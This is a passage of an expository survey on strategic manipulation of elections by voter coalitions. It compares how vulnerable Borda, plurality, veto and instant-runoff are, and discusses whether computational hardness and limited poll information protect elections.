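| 0 (p is the runner-up) | 106 | 26 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 500 | 667 |
| 0.4 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.6 | 6,000 | 1,500 | impossible |

The first row is of order √N and the next two are of order N. At θ = 0.6, only 2,000 voters prefer p to the favourite. Together they can gain 4,000 points for p, which isn't enough.

Plurality has a critical value of (m−2)/(3m−2), or 3/13 with five candidates, so it resists switchers better than Borda here, although Borda dominates it under impartial culture. Each reference ballot gives the favourite the largest possible lead over candidate 2 under plurality, but a lead of only one point under Borda. Veto has a critical value of 1 because reference voters veto only candidate m, which leaves the other candidates nearly level however large θ is. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places,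 has a critical value of 0.

Durand compared the predictions with profiles derived from Netflix film ratings and from real political elections, with 3 to 11 candidates. The order of the rules by vulnerability mostly matched the predictions, except for Bucklin and some rules based on vetoes. The political elections were much less vulnerable than the Netflix profiles, so the model predicts which rules are more vulnerable but not how often manipulation is possible. An election counts as manipulable in this test even if the coalition would have to include thousands of voters.

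### Does computational hardness protect elections?

Zuckerman and colleagues think the computational barrier that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed matters most when the voters are software agents. Such agents can constantly look for manipulations, and complexity theory describes the limits on what they can compute. In this setting, an NP-hardness proof is at least evidence that no fast method works on every election.

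The main objection to treating hardness as a barrier is that, under scoring rules, it leaves little uncertainty about how many manipulators are needed. Under Borda, the greedy algorithm's error of at most one manipulator matters only if the coalition has exactly the minimum number of members, k*, which is unlikely when k* varies over a range of about √N for N voters. If the chosen candidate p is the runner-up, k* is easy to compute. Under an arbitrary scoring rule with m candidates, the uncertainty is at most m−2. With ten candidates and a million voters, that is at most 8 manipulators, while k* is typically around 1,000 in a near-tie and tens of thousands when there is a clear favourite. Xia adds that a coalition can use the four-way theorem to estimate roughly how many voters it needs without any computation, and concludes that hardness may be only a weak barrier.

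The √N theorems fix the number of candidates, whereas the NP-hardness proofs concern coalitions of two facing many candidates. Adding a third manipulator to such a coalition is a large increase and may not be possible. NP-hardness may therefore still protect elections, but only against small coalitions facing many candidates. Even in those cases, the hard elections need very special score gaps, and Average Fit almost always found the minimum in the elections that Davies and colleagues tested.

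Berker and colleagues also criticize the use of random preferences, because measuring how often manipulation is possible requires assuming a distribution of preferences that is often far from realistic. Mossel and colleagues defend simple distributions because they want to refute a very broad claim, that some good voting rule is hard to manipulate on average under any sufficiently rich distribution. One such distribution under which manipulation is easy is enough to refute it. A particular kind of real election could still be hard to manipulate, but somebody would have to show which kind.

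Procaccia and Rosenschein tried to settle the matter with junta distributions, which are meant to be especially hard to manipulate. An algorithm that does well on these should do well on any reasonable distribution, and they proved that the greedy algorithm does well on a junta distribution for scoring rules with a fixed number of candidates. Erdélyi and colleagues then showed that the approach fails to identify the hard distributions for satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, though their work was inconclusive about voting. In 2009 Zuckerman and colleagues, two of whom had devised the junta approach, conceded that a link between the frequency of manipulation and average-case hardness was still missing.

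Mossel and colleagues take the smooth transition at √N as another sign that manipulation is easy in practice. In many NP-complete problems, the hardest cases cluster where the answer flips abruptly from no to yes, while smooth transitions often accompany easy problems, such as deciding whether a graph can be coloured with two colours. This argument is only an analogy, but experiments also suggest that manipulation is easy. Toby Walsh's *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) studied coalitions near the critical size under veto with weighted voters. His *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) tested single-seat elections, where the rule is instant-runoff voting, with as many candidates as truthful voters. A coalition of about √N voters casting identical ballots could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time, and finding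 that ballot took less computation as the coalition grew.

Finding members and knowing the scores are more serious obstacles for a coalition. In a near-tie between two candidates with 10,000 voters, the lead is typically about 100 votes, but a random poll of 1,000 voters estimates it with a standard error of about 300. The coalition can't tell whether it needs 50 members or 500, or whether p is already winning. When there is a clear favourite, the poll is accurate enough, but the coalition must then include a fixed share of the electorate. Xia suggests increasing these obstacles by limiting what voters know about each other's ballots, and also proposes adding randomness to the rule or holding several rounds of voting.
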